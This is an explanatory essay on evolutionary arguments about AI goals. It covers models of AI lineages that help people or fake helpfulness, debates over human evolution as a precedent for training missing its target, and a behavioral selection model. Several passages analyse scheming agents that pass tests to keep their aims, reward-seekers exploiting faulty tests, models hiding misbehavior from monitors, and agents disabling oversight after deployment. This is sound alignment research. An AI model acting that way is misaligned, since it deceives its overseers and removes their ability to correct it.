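Lo and Zhao ask when an AI lineage gains by using resources to help people. Each member of a lineage is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. In each cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year, a member can use a fraction c of its resources to do something useful for people. Otherwise it is self-directed and uses all its resources to make more copies. The lineage's heritable trait is the share of its members that help people.

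Most cycles are normal, and in these a self-directed member leaves m copies. With probability p, however, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, because its members share weights and infrastructure. The lineage then continues only as far as someone restores it. People restore a helpful member with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. A member that people restore leaves h_H copies, and every member also leaves h_A copies through the lineage's own efforts.

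| Average number of copies | Shared failure (probability p) | Normal cycle (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful member | s × h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed member | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

Self-directed members do better than helpful ones in every normal cycle but worse in failures. Failures matter a great deal because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, so one total loss ends a lineage, however fast it grew before.

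Suppose each cycle has a 5% chance of a failure. After a failure, AIs can't restore themselves, and people restore one copy of each member that helps and none of the others. In a normal cycle, members that don't help double, and helping reduces a member's growth factor by 10%. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure. A lineage whose members all help keeps its size in failures and grows by a factor of 1.8 in normal cycles. One in which half the members help loses half its members in a failure but grows by a factor of 1.9 otherwise. After 100 cycles with five failures, the mixed lineage is about five times as large as the fully helpful one. Selection therefore favors some helping even though it slows growth in 95% of cycles.

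The general benefit to humanity doesn't affect this result. If helpful AI makes people richer and they buy more computing power for every lineage, self-directed lineages gain just as much, without the disadvantage that comes with helping. In this model, dependence on people makes AI helpful, as Butler expected, only if people give most of their support to the systems that help them.

### The two thresholds

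If people restore systems after failures but offer no rewards in normal cycles, the share of helpful members that selection favors is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

A negative result means that no members help, and a result above 1 means that all do. The p/c term is the value of helping as insurance. The formula subtracts one amount because people restore some self-directed members by mistake, and another because the lineage can restore itself. Setting f* to zero gives the two thresholds. Helping survives only if targeting accuracy is above s_min or, equivalently, if AI's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's, is below h_max.

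s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

h_max = (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

The table uses a failure probability of 2% and a cost of 10%.

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-restoration relative to human restoration (h_A/h_H) | Share that helps (f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.14 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0 |

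With these numbers, helping dies out if accuracy falls to about 85.5%, even when AI depends entirely on people. It also dies out once AI can do about a fifth as much restoring as people can, even when accuracy is perfect.

Rewards in normal cycles can make both thresholds irrelevant. Suppose people judge systems with the same accuracy and give those they judge helpful an extra fraction B of the normal yield. All members then help if (2s − 1)B is at least c. At 95% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of just over 11% is enough, however well AI can restore itself. Lo and Zhao point out that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2s − 1 in place of relatedness.

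Without such rewards, selection can end a lineage's dependence on people. At 95% accuracy and with one copy per rescue, each unit of resources a lineage devotes to helping yields nine units of extra restoration. If a unit devoted to its own backups yielded more than nine, selection would favor backups and eliminate helping. Helping can also disappear as the number of AI systems grows, because a fixed human capacity to restore them provides less restoration for each one.

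Even if AI gives people some help, it may not be enough for them to survive. Suppose a unit of self-directed activity reduces human population growth half as much as a unit of helpful activity increases it. As AI comes to vastly outnumber people, at least a third of its activity then has to be helpful to keep the human population from shrinking. In the table, selection never favors more than 20% helpful activity. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually falls to zero. But even AI that rarely helps people can't drive them extinct if it can't restore itself at all and people's ability to restore it shrinks with their numbers, because their decline would shrink the AI population too.

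Nobody knows the real values of these parameters. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they chose for illustration, with no self-restoration, and found enough helping for humans to survive in 2.4% of them. When they added a reward worth 20% of the normal yield, the figure rose to 36.4%. They warn against reading these percentages as probabilities of real outcomes, but the increase suggests that regular rewards could matter much more than rescue after rare failures.

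### Why people might stop checking

Both rewards and restoration require people to put effort into finding out which systems really help, and the benefit of that effort is what economists call a public good. Suppose a million companies each spend $10 a month checking, and the resulting improvement in AI is worth $30 a month to every company, whether or not it checks. A company that stops checking saves $10 and loses almost nothing, since 999,999 others still check. But if they all stop, each loses $30 to save $10.

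Lo and Zhao model this as selection among people, some of whom inherit a tendency to check. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the checkers carry an extra burden, so their numbers grow more slowly and they eventually disappear. If checkers keep part of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it to raise overall accuracy above the threshold.

A heritable human tendency would take many generations to disappear, so this version of the argument helps little in forecasting the next few decades. The incentive it describes could take effect much faster, because a company can drop an expensive check within a month. Governments can counter that incentive by paying for evaluations or requiring them, as they do with other public goods.

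### When penalties favor faking

People can also deny computing power or deployment to systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system under this penalty: self-directed systems, helpful ones, ones that fake helpfulness, and ones that escape human control. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10%, faking by 15% and escaping by 20%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of the self-directed and helpful systems. The table gives each type's growth relative to an unpenalized self-directed system.

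| Loss of growth for a system judged self-directed | Self-directed | Helpful | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helpful systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Self-directed systems grow fastest when the penalty is weaker, and fakers do when it is more severe, because fakers always pass evaluation while some helpful systems are misjudged and penalized. Concealment has also occurred in training, where penalizing a model for misbehavior in its written reasoning led it to hide the misbehavior.

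Lenient penalties aren't safer in general. If evaluators misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, even the maximum penalty would leave helpful systems ahead of fakers. And if faking took less effort than helping, no penalty would make helpful systems win.

Penalties also stop working once people lose control of replication. Suppose people then support helpful and self-directed systems equally, fully helpful systems make 5% fewer copies per cycle, and 50 AI cycles fit into one human generation. The ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems would fall to about 8% of its starting value within that generation.

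### The assumptions that reverse the conclusions

The two models lead to opposite advice about human judgment. Harris would keep it out of decisions about computing power, because AI systems can evolve to deceive people. Lo and Zhao want people to judge AI more carefully, because human support is what makes helping advantageous for AI systems.

The difference comes mainly from how much a lineage loses by faking helpfulness. In Harris's model, it loses nothing by deception. In Lo and Zhao's insurance model, no lineage can fake, because people's mistakes are random errors, and in their example with penalties, a lineage loses more by faking than by helping. Suppose a lineage in the insurance model could use 5% of its resources to look as helpful as one that uses 10% to actually help. People would rescue both equally often, but the faker would grow faster in every normal cycle and replace the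 real helper. It would therefore be very useful to know whether an AI system loses more by helping people or by looking helpful.

| Conclusion | A change that reverses it |
|---|---|
| Average fitness rises to its maximum | Programs keep no locked copies, and their successors get worse |
| Selection favors deception as well as ability | Evaluators catch deception often enough that it lowers fitness |
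| Selection favors some helping as insurance | Targeting falls below s_min, or self-restoration rises above h_max |
| Helping dies out once AI can restore itself | Well-targeted rewards cover the cost of helping |
| Checking dies out among people | Checkers keep enough of the benefit, and enough people already check |
| Severe penalties favor faking | Evaluators make fewer mistakes about helpful systems |

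The insurance result also depends on members of a lineage acting independently. A lineage hedges by having some members help while others multiply. If all members do the same thing in each cycle, the lineage loses this hedge, and selection favors either full helping or none. With a failure probability of 2%, a cost of 10% and perfect targeting, some helping persists among independent members until self-restoration reaches 0.20 of human restoration. If all members act together, the limit is about 0.006. Copies of one model share weights and may well behave alike on similar tasks, so the lower figure could be closer to reality.

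### How close the assumptions are to present practice

Harris's model requires AI systems that design their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how far this has gone at the company. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

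For the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and separate Claude raters scored the level of automation. The 26% is uncertain because a company's model may overstate its own contribution. But that bias alone wouldn't explain the rise since February unless the raters' bias also grew.

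The design part of Harris's model is therefore partly in place and growing quickly, but the selection part is further from present practice. In the model, many programs propose successors, and people divide computing power among the resulting lines. Anthropic's figures describe people and AI working together on one company's models, not programs competing to design the best descendants.

Lo and Zhao's insurance mechanism has no clear counterpart today. They have no record of the kind of shared failure they describe, so they can't estimate its probability. When a popular chatbot goes down, its owner has a commercial reason to restore it whether or not it has benefited humanity. Rewards in normal times are more realistic, since customers pay for AI every month. But customers mostly reward AI for serving them, even when that harms others.

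Targeting accuracy may be the hardest condition to maintain as AI does more work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Automatic monitors do most of the checking. According to IT之家, they flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. Targeting accuracy at such a company therefore depends largely on the monitors. If the monitors come from the same lineage as the agents they check, they may share the agents' blind spots. Their errors would then cluster on the same kinds of misbehavior, whereas Lo and Zhao assume that errors are random.

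## Human evolution as a precedent for AI training

The argument that training will miss its target concerns a single training process, so it doesn't depend on competition between AI systems. Natural selection favored whatever left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception and drink sodas sweetened with sucralose, which provides no calories. These people understand that sex can lead to children and that sugar provides energy, but they want sex and sweetness for their own sake. Technology lets them have both without the children and calories that made those desires spread. Similarly, training an AI system to do one thing might produce a system that pursues another, and the difference might not show until the system had new options.

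### From an analogy to a forecast

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gave the argument its technical form. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on some objective. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that perform well. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A trained neural network could also be an optimizer if it plans by comparing possible actions against an objective of its own. The paper distinguishes inner alignment, the problem of making that objective match the training objective, from outer alignment, the problem of making the training objective match what the developers want.

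One example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same score, however long training lasts. In a maze with a blue door and a red object, the second agent will skillfully navigate to the red object instead of the door.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate this distinction. Natural selection, the outer process, produced brains that plan. Most people don't care how common their genes become, and someone who decides not to have children may do very badly by that measure. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

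Six years later, Yudkowsky and Soares devoted a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to the comparison. The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains why selection tends to produce desires for proxies, things that merely accompany success. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and reproduce would need to understand winter, food and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before they could have had a brain capable of this, so selection favored an instinct to hide nuts. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water and ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced. In people, linking pleasure to the taste of sugar took a much simpler genetic change than linking it to nutrition would have.

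Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to find similar shortcuts, and they think flattery is one. Training often rewarded models for flattering users and seems to have given them something like an impulse to flatter, which can persist even when a user is becoming psychotic. Much of the training data also fits the goal "make the user say you helped" as well as the goal "help the user".

They conclude that a superintelligent AI would pursue strange goals and that human extinction would be a side effect. The human precedent is mainly relevant to the first step of this forecast, the mismatch between training and goals. The forecast also requires that developers fail to correct the mismatch, that the system pursue its goals relentlessly, and that nobody be able to stop it. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the whole forecast would have a 41% chance.

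### Genomes, brains and weights

Critics object that natural selection and gradient descent adjust different things. Natural selection changes genomes, each of which builds a brain that then learns for a lifetime, and much of what the brain has learned is lost when the person dies. Gradient descent adjusts the learned system itself. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the population's genes.

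Pope considers ancestral and modern people separate training runs, not one trained system in two environments. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it because eating it triggers the brain's reward system, so the liking comes from new training and not from applying what was learned in the ancestral environment to a modern one. On this view, human evolution is no evidence that an AI system will behave differently after training.

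Pope makes a similar objection to a second argument from human evolution, that AI's abilities will leap suddenly as human abilities did. He attributes the human leap to culture, which let each generation pass on part of what it had learned. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survived, he calculates, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers have no comparable gain left to make, since they already use most of their computing power for the learning itself. Pope still thinks AI progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems contribute to AI research, but he would base that forecast on evidence about AI.

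In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes instead likens the genome to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained model. Engineers then take the place of natural selection. He doubts that an automated search will design the learning algorithm, because learning algorithms take too much computing power to test millions of times and are simple enough for people to invent. He says he has no idea whether human design or automated search would make safe AI easier, and he expects very difficult inner alignment problems with both.

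Defenders of the precedent reply that selecting for a result, whether by adjusting genes or weights, doesn't guarantee a mind that wants it. One participant in an online debate supports this point despite finding evolution an unhelpful analogy. The participant imagines a designer called Ev, who gives early humans sensible drives, such as a liking for sugar, so that they will have many descendants. A hundred thousand years later, she finds them reading horoscopes, playing video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Although Ev chose every reward deliberately, she didn't foresee what people would come to care about.

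The two sides also disagree about human psychology. Byrnes, answering CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, mentions a school of thought, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, that gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school than he is. If genes specify human values in detail, natural selection shaped minds more directly than Pope allows, and human evolution is a more relevant precedent for AI training.

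Pope's objection weakens the inference from ice cream to AI, but trained networks make this kind of mistake too. *What goals will AIs have?* describes a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it toward the top right corner. This is a real version of the red-door example, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with evolution.

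### Developers can watch and correct

Unlike AI training, human evolution had no one supervising it. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope points out that the ancestral environment contained no ice cream, so evolution couldn't penalize people for wanting it. AI developers can invent a situation that a model has never met, see how the model behaves, and penalize the behavior they don't want. The philosopher William MacAskill adds that developers can also look for problems inside the network and train against any general desire for power.

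Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that review in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but he thinks they mostly use them to patch symptoms. For example, developers work hard to train a model to behave, but the training fails when users write in Portuguese. Bensinger also doubts that raising AI's abilities gradually would make testing reliable. He compares it to giving a general one new soldier a day. Testing the general's loyalty while he is too weak to stage a coup may not show what he would do once he could succeed.

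How much correction helps depends on what the tests miss. Suppose training leaves a model with ten unintended tendencies, and developers have an 80% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. They would then have about an 11% chance of catching all ten, compared with about 90% if their chance of catching each one were 99%. Bensinger's example of the general is a reason to doubt that the chances are independent, because a single test program could miss every tendency that appears only when a system can seize power. Correction is a good reason to expect fewer mismatches in AI than in human evolution, but it is less reassuring about mismatches that appear only when the stakes are high.

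### Models start from human text

Natural selection couldn't have given early humans a desire to maximize their genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. Language models, however, learn what people mean by "honest" and "helpful" during pretraining, before developers start to shape their conduct. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published his critique of the book, thinks this makes it more likely that human concepts will guide what models do. He also points out that fairly basic training has produced good behavior that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He argues that anyone who treats a model's strange failures as evidence should treat its successes as evidence too.

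Defenders answer that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. Early humans understood what grandchildren were, and a desire for as many as possible would have served fitness much better than desires for comfort, status and sweet food. Yet few people organize their lives around having grandchildren, so the missing concept can't be the whole explanation. But natural selection had to work through a genome, which can't easily refer to an idea that the brain will only learn later. Gradient descent can strengthen the link between a concept the network already has and the network's behavior, so Carlsmith's point still largely holds.

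Carlsmith shares part of the worry. He expects AI systems' motivations to remain strange in important ways, and he thinks it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down power. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how much safety requires. An AI that reshaped the whole future to suit its values would need exactly the right values, but one that follows instructions needs only to reject the opportunities for rogue behavior that it actually encounters. Carlsmith compares such an AI to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

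### Whether evolution failed

Some critics deny that the human case was a failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges humans enormously successful by the number of copies of their genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, which amounts to wanting their heritable traits to continue. On this view, people's drives other than the drive to reproduce may have helped, because they led to industrial civilization and a population explosion. A species that cared only about reproduction might have had a much smaller population.

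In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares replies to the suggestion that caring about children is close enough to caring about genetic fitness. He argues that the best outcome by any standard is often extreme, so two standards that agree in ordinary circumstances could lead someone with enough power to create very different worlds.

One side points to the large population that natural selection produced, and the other to the fact that it did not produce people who want the largest possible one. Whether this difference matters depends on what people do as they gain more options. If women in a population average 1.5 children each and 2.1 would keep its size constant, the population shrinks by 29% per generation, to about 3.5% of its original size after ten. The drives that took humanity past eight billion people could therefore also reduce its numbers. The decline might not last, because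 selection continues and people who want larger families leave more descendants. Similarly, developers could retrain a model that began to pursue the wrong things, provided they still controlled it.

### What a single case can support

Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the weakest version of the argument, that a process which selects for one result can produce a mind with other goals. Defenders think human evolution deserves attention partly because nothing else is like it. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* calls it "our only example" of an outer process that produced a general intelligence.

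Bensinger denies that he infers the fate of AI from the single case of human evolution. He uses evolution to illustrate that the link between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind pursues is complex and contingent. He also argues, without appealing to evolution, that training for success tends to produce many internal tendencies that happen to balance out to success in training. He adds that today's models show signs of such a mixture, and that developers' fixes seem to leave the underlying causes in place. This version of the argument relies on observations of AI systems, so anyone can check it without settling how similar evolution and gradient descent are.

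A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Suppose someone begins by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. One failure raises their estimate of the chance that the next attempt will fail from 50% to 67%, but they should still see a 25% chance that most attempts succeed. Even this conclusion assumes that the next attempt resembles the first.

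The weight of the precedent depends heavily on whether evolution and AI training are alike in the relevant ways. Under a pessimistic hypothesis, training misses its target 90% of the time, and under an optimistic one, 10% of the time. If the two processes are alike, the human failure has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises a 20% belief in the pessimistic hypothesis to 69%. If there is only a 20% chance that they are alike, and the human failure otherwise had a 50% chance of happening under either hypothesis, the ratio drops to about 1.4 and the 20% rises only to about 26%. Squirrels and beavers show that proxies are common among evolved animals, but they hardly change this calculation because they are products of the same process as people.

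Direct evidence can make the precedent unnecessary. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the precedent to the death tolls of past wars. They are a reasonable guide to the deaths in a new war before it begins, but nobody relies on them once there are reports from the war itself. Researchers can now train a network, change its surroundings and see what it does, as they did in the cheese experiment.

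### Breeding and childhood as comparisons

Critics who reject human evolution as a guide often suggest animal breeding or childhood learning instead, and each leads to a different forecast.

| Comparison | What shapes the mind | Forecast for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Selection among genomes, with nobody choosing | Goals that separate from the training target when new options appear | Nobody tested or corrected the result |
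| Animal breeding | People who choose the parents and the surroundings | Roughly the dispositions that developers select | Bred animals never became able to overpower their breeders |
| Childhood learning | Experience and reward within one life | Values that depend on rewards and on examples | Children have inborn drives that nobody chose |

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* favors domestication over natural selection as an analogy for AI training, because developers choose a model's data and rewards much as breeders choose an animal's surroundings. Dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly thinks that if humans had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, those traits would probably hold across the present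 range of human behavior. If the friendliest and smartest people kept running the breeding program, he expects it would break down only far beyond present human abilities.

The comparison with dogs isn't entirely comforting. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace people with owners who love them and play with them more than any human could. Breeding also lacks the huge increase in capability that makes human evolution a worrying precedent.

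Pope prefers to compare AI training with learning within a lifetime, because brains and networks both learn through many small adjustments. This comparison counts against the common fear that AI systems will care only about their own reward. As *What goals will AIs have?* points out, most people aren't obsessed with their own reinforcement, although drug addicts come close. The brain's reward system also makes some cruelty and cheating enjoyable, and parents can't change that system. Developers, by contrast, can choose what to reward, which helps if they choose well and can measure what they chose.

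Someone who estimates an 80% chance of mismatched goals by analogy with human evolution might estimate 30% by analogy with dog breeding. The difference comes from the choice of analogy and not from anything about AI, so a forecaster who picks the analogy that fits an existing opinion learns nothing from it. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends studying models directly. Gradient descent also has its own quirks. For example, a small amount of training on a narrow task can sometimes change a model's whole personality, which recent rewards rarely do to a person.

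### Different motivations behind the same behavior

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out the behavioral selection model, which applies the logic of selection to the inside of a network without relying on a comparison with any animal. They treat an AI system's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations in the network that influence its behavior. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward, so a pattern tends to persist if it causes behavior that leads training to select it. In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favors actions expected to bring about a particular result. The term describes how a system behaves and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

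The model predicts which motivations will persist by tracing a chain of causes. A coding agent's actions determine which tests its program passes, and the tests help determine its reward. The reward affects selection, meaning which patterns still influence the agent when the company deploys it. Those patterns then affect what happens later. Training can favor a motivation aimed at the reward, which comes before selection in the chain, or one aimed at long-term power, which comes after it.

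Suppose an agent in training has to fix a bug in a payroll program, and the tests are accurate. An agent with the intended motivation fixes the bug because the user asked it to. A reward-seeking agent fixes it because passing the tests earns reward. A scheming agent fixes it because a low score would lead to changes in its weights, and it wants to keep its present aims until it can gain power after deployment. All three write the same code and get the same reward, so gradient descent on that reward doesn't favor any of the three motivations. A correct repair is equally likely under each motivation, so an observer who had thought them 70%, 20% and 10% likely would keep those figures.

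Other situations can separate the three.

| Situation | Intended | Reward-seeking | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are accurate | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug |
| One test is wrong, and only a trick will pass it | Reports the error and earns less | Uses the trick | Uses the trick to protect its influence |
| Developers offer a high reward for obvious sabotage | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses, so that developers will deploy it |
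| After deployment, it could disable oversight undetected | Leaves oversight alone | Hard to predict | Probably disables it |

The faulty test shows how a flawed reward can select against the motivation that developers want. If each such task reduced the intended motivation's influence by 1% relative to the others, 200 tasks would leave it with about 13% of its original relative influence. Real training may stop long before 200 such tasks, and a model that never tries the trick is never rewarded for it. Testing before deployment doesn't fully solve the problem. Offering a model a reward for sabotage can expose a reward-seeker, but a competent schemer would pass this test.

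Mallen and Shlegeris also describe patchworks of motivations that together earn high reward. An agent might care about passing tests when it writes code and about pleasing people when it chats. Whether a patchwork would be harmless after deployment depends on the motivations in it.

Selection doesn't settle which motivation a model ends up with, so the forecast depends on what else makes some motivations more likely than others. Pretraining on human text may favor familiar human motives, and developers can make the intended motivation prominent by describing it to the model. Scheming requires extra reasoning to work out how each task serves a distant goal, and training may favor shorter reasoning. But a vast number of long-term goals would lead to scheming. One commenter objected that counting possible goals means little without evidence about which ones networks tend to learn. Mallen and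 Shlegeris are uncertain how these considerations balance out.

In a later clarification, Mallen still considered the model useful for the short and medium term but wished he had been clearer about what it leaves out. The most important omission is reflection. An AI system that deliberates about its own motivations might change them, and he thinks this could turn out to be the main cause of what AI systems want. The model also omits much of the influence of culture. As AI systems gain lasting memory and better ways to communicate, ideas could spread among copies after deployment and alter their motivations. Mallen points out that culture, rather than ancestral selection, explains a great deal of human motivation. If it also explains much of why people now choose small families, then the standard example of selection missing its target is in large part a result of ideas that spread long after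 selection had shaped the human brain.

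## What evolutionary biology predicts well, and where adaptive explanations fail

Human evolution is a single precedent, but biologists have made predictions about many other species. Their uneven record is a guide to how far to trust forecasts based on natural selection. They have predicted the proportion of sons in wasp families to within a few percentage points, but they have also expected animals to limit their breeding for the good of the group, which animals rarely do.

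### Sons and daughters in wasps

Most animals produce about as many sons as daughters. Ronald Fisher's explanation, which *Beyond sex allocation* summarizes, is that the rarer sex has an advantage in mating. Parents that produce more of the rarer sex therefore have more grandchildren, which pushes the population back toward equal numbers.

In 1967 W. D. Hamilton worked out when this reasoning fails. In many small wasps, the young mate where they hatched, and then only the daughters fly off to lay eggs elsewhere. If one mother laid all the eggs in a place, her sons compete only with each other, so she needs just enough of them to mate with her daughters. If several mothers laid there, her sons also compete with unrelated males, and extra sons become worthwhile. Biologists call this local mate competition. Shuker, Pen and colleagues (2005), in *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition*,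 give Hamilton's formula for N mothers that share a place:

best share of sons = (N − 1) / 2N

Suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each, and every mother in the population produces half sons. Each mother then passes on her genes through her 50 daughters and the 50 females her sons mate with, 100 in all. If one mother produces only 25 sons while the other still produces 50, she has 75 daughters, and her sons mate with a third of the 125 females present, so she passes on her genes through about 117 females. Her type therefore spreads. Once every mother produces 25 sons, each passes on her genes through 150 females, and a mother that produces 24 or 26 sons does slightly worse. The stable share of sons is therefore 25%, which matches the formula for two mothers.

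Wasps are good for testing this because a mother controls the sex of each egg. Fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons. Inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters, which slightly lowers the best share of sons. The table compares the predictions with typical figures from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* for wasps that breed inside figs.

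| Mothers in one fig | Simple formula | Corrected for inbreeding | Typical fig wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough sons to mate with the daughters | The same | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | 40% |

These round figures make the fit look closer than it is. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, compared predictions with data species by species. The average share of sons was 1.5 percentage points too low with two mothers and 4.3 points too low with three. They think claims of a close fit are exaggerated. Even so, few theories of behavior are accurate to within five percentage points.

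Cook, Boulton and colleagues (2018), in *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation*, confirmed that *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, lays a larger share of sons when more mothers are present. Shuker and colleagues tested a finer prediction by giving single females a fresh pupa beside one that another female had already used. As their model predicted, females that laid in the fresh pupa produced a larger share of sons than females with two fresh pupae did. But the model put the best share of sons at 14%, and the wasps produced 25.6%, well outside the margin of error. The model also wrongly predicted that a female that used both pupae would lay only daughters in the fresh one.

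The theory predicts the direction of change better than the exact amount, partly because small errors barely reduce the wasps' fitness. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that a mother alone in a fig has 80% higher fitness if she lays 10% sons rather than 50%. But when two mothers share a fig and the best choice is 45 sons among 210 eggs, laying anywhere from 42 to 48 sons lowers a mother's fitness by no more than about 0.1%.

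A correct prediction doesn't establish how the animal achieves the result. Fig wasps produce a larger share of sons when several mothers lay in the same fig, as Hamilton's formula predicts, but this can happen without any mother responding to her rivals. Mothers lay most of their sons first, so when crowding makes each lay fewer eggs, most of the missing eggs are daughters. *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* attributes the whole shift to this effect in the wasps it studied in China, though Greeff and Kjellberg list 13 species in which mothers also lay more sons when other mothers are present. In unnaturally crowded figs, the broods become mostly male, which Hamilton's formula never predicts, so a habit that suited the usual conditions gives a poor result in new ones.

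### Predictable bacteria and an unpredictable mutation

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. The researchers also freeze samples, so they can later thaw ancestors and make them compete with their descendants.

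According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population gained about 70% in fitness over 50,000 generations, and typical pairs of populations differed by only a few percent. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues tested two curves previously fitted to those generations. Fitness approaches a ceiling in the first curve, while in the second, a power law, it rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling. For the next 10,000 generations, the first curve predicted a gain of 0.5% and the power law 1.7%. The nine populations they could test gained 2.7% on average, which rules out the first curve but could differ from the power law's prediction by chance.

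This success came from extending a measured trend. General expectations had done worse. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that a biologist 20 years earlier might have predicted that the bacteria would reach their optimum within a few thousand generations. Fitness here means success in direct competition. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone, so the forecast of rising fitness did not imply larger populations.

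The liquid also contains citrate, a food that *E. coli* normally can't use in the presence of oxygen. At about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it, and the cells with this ability took over the flask. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that no other population had done so after 30 years. If each population had the same chance of evolving the ability, one success in 12 is compatible with any chance from about 0.2% to 38%. Twelve populations in identical flasks are therefore enough to predict the rise in fitness closely, but they barely constrain the probability of the experiment's most important change.

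### Antibiotic resistance and influenza

The development of antibiotic resistance is probably the best-known successful prediction in evolutionary biology. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too weak to kill bacteria could make them resistant. The bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the resistant share of *Staphylococcus* infections at one London hospital rose from about 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948.

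Microbiologists can measure the supply of resistant variants before any patient takes the drug. They grow many small cultures, spread each one on a plate that contains the antibiotic, and count the plates on which nothing grows. Lenski and colleagues use this formula:

mutation rate = −ln(share of cultures with no resistant cells) ÷ cells tested per culture

Suppose 12 of 24 cultures contain no resistant cells, and each test covers 100 million cells. The mutation rate is then 0.69 divided by 100 million, or about 7 mutations per billion cells. An infection of 10 billion cells would have produced about 70 separate resistance mutations before treatment began, and the drug would then kill the cells competing with the resistant ones.

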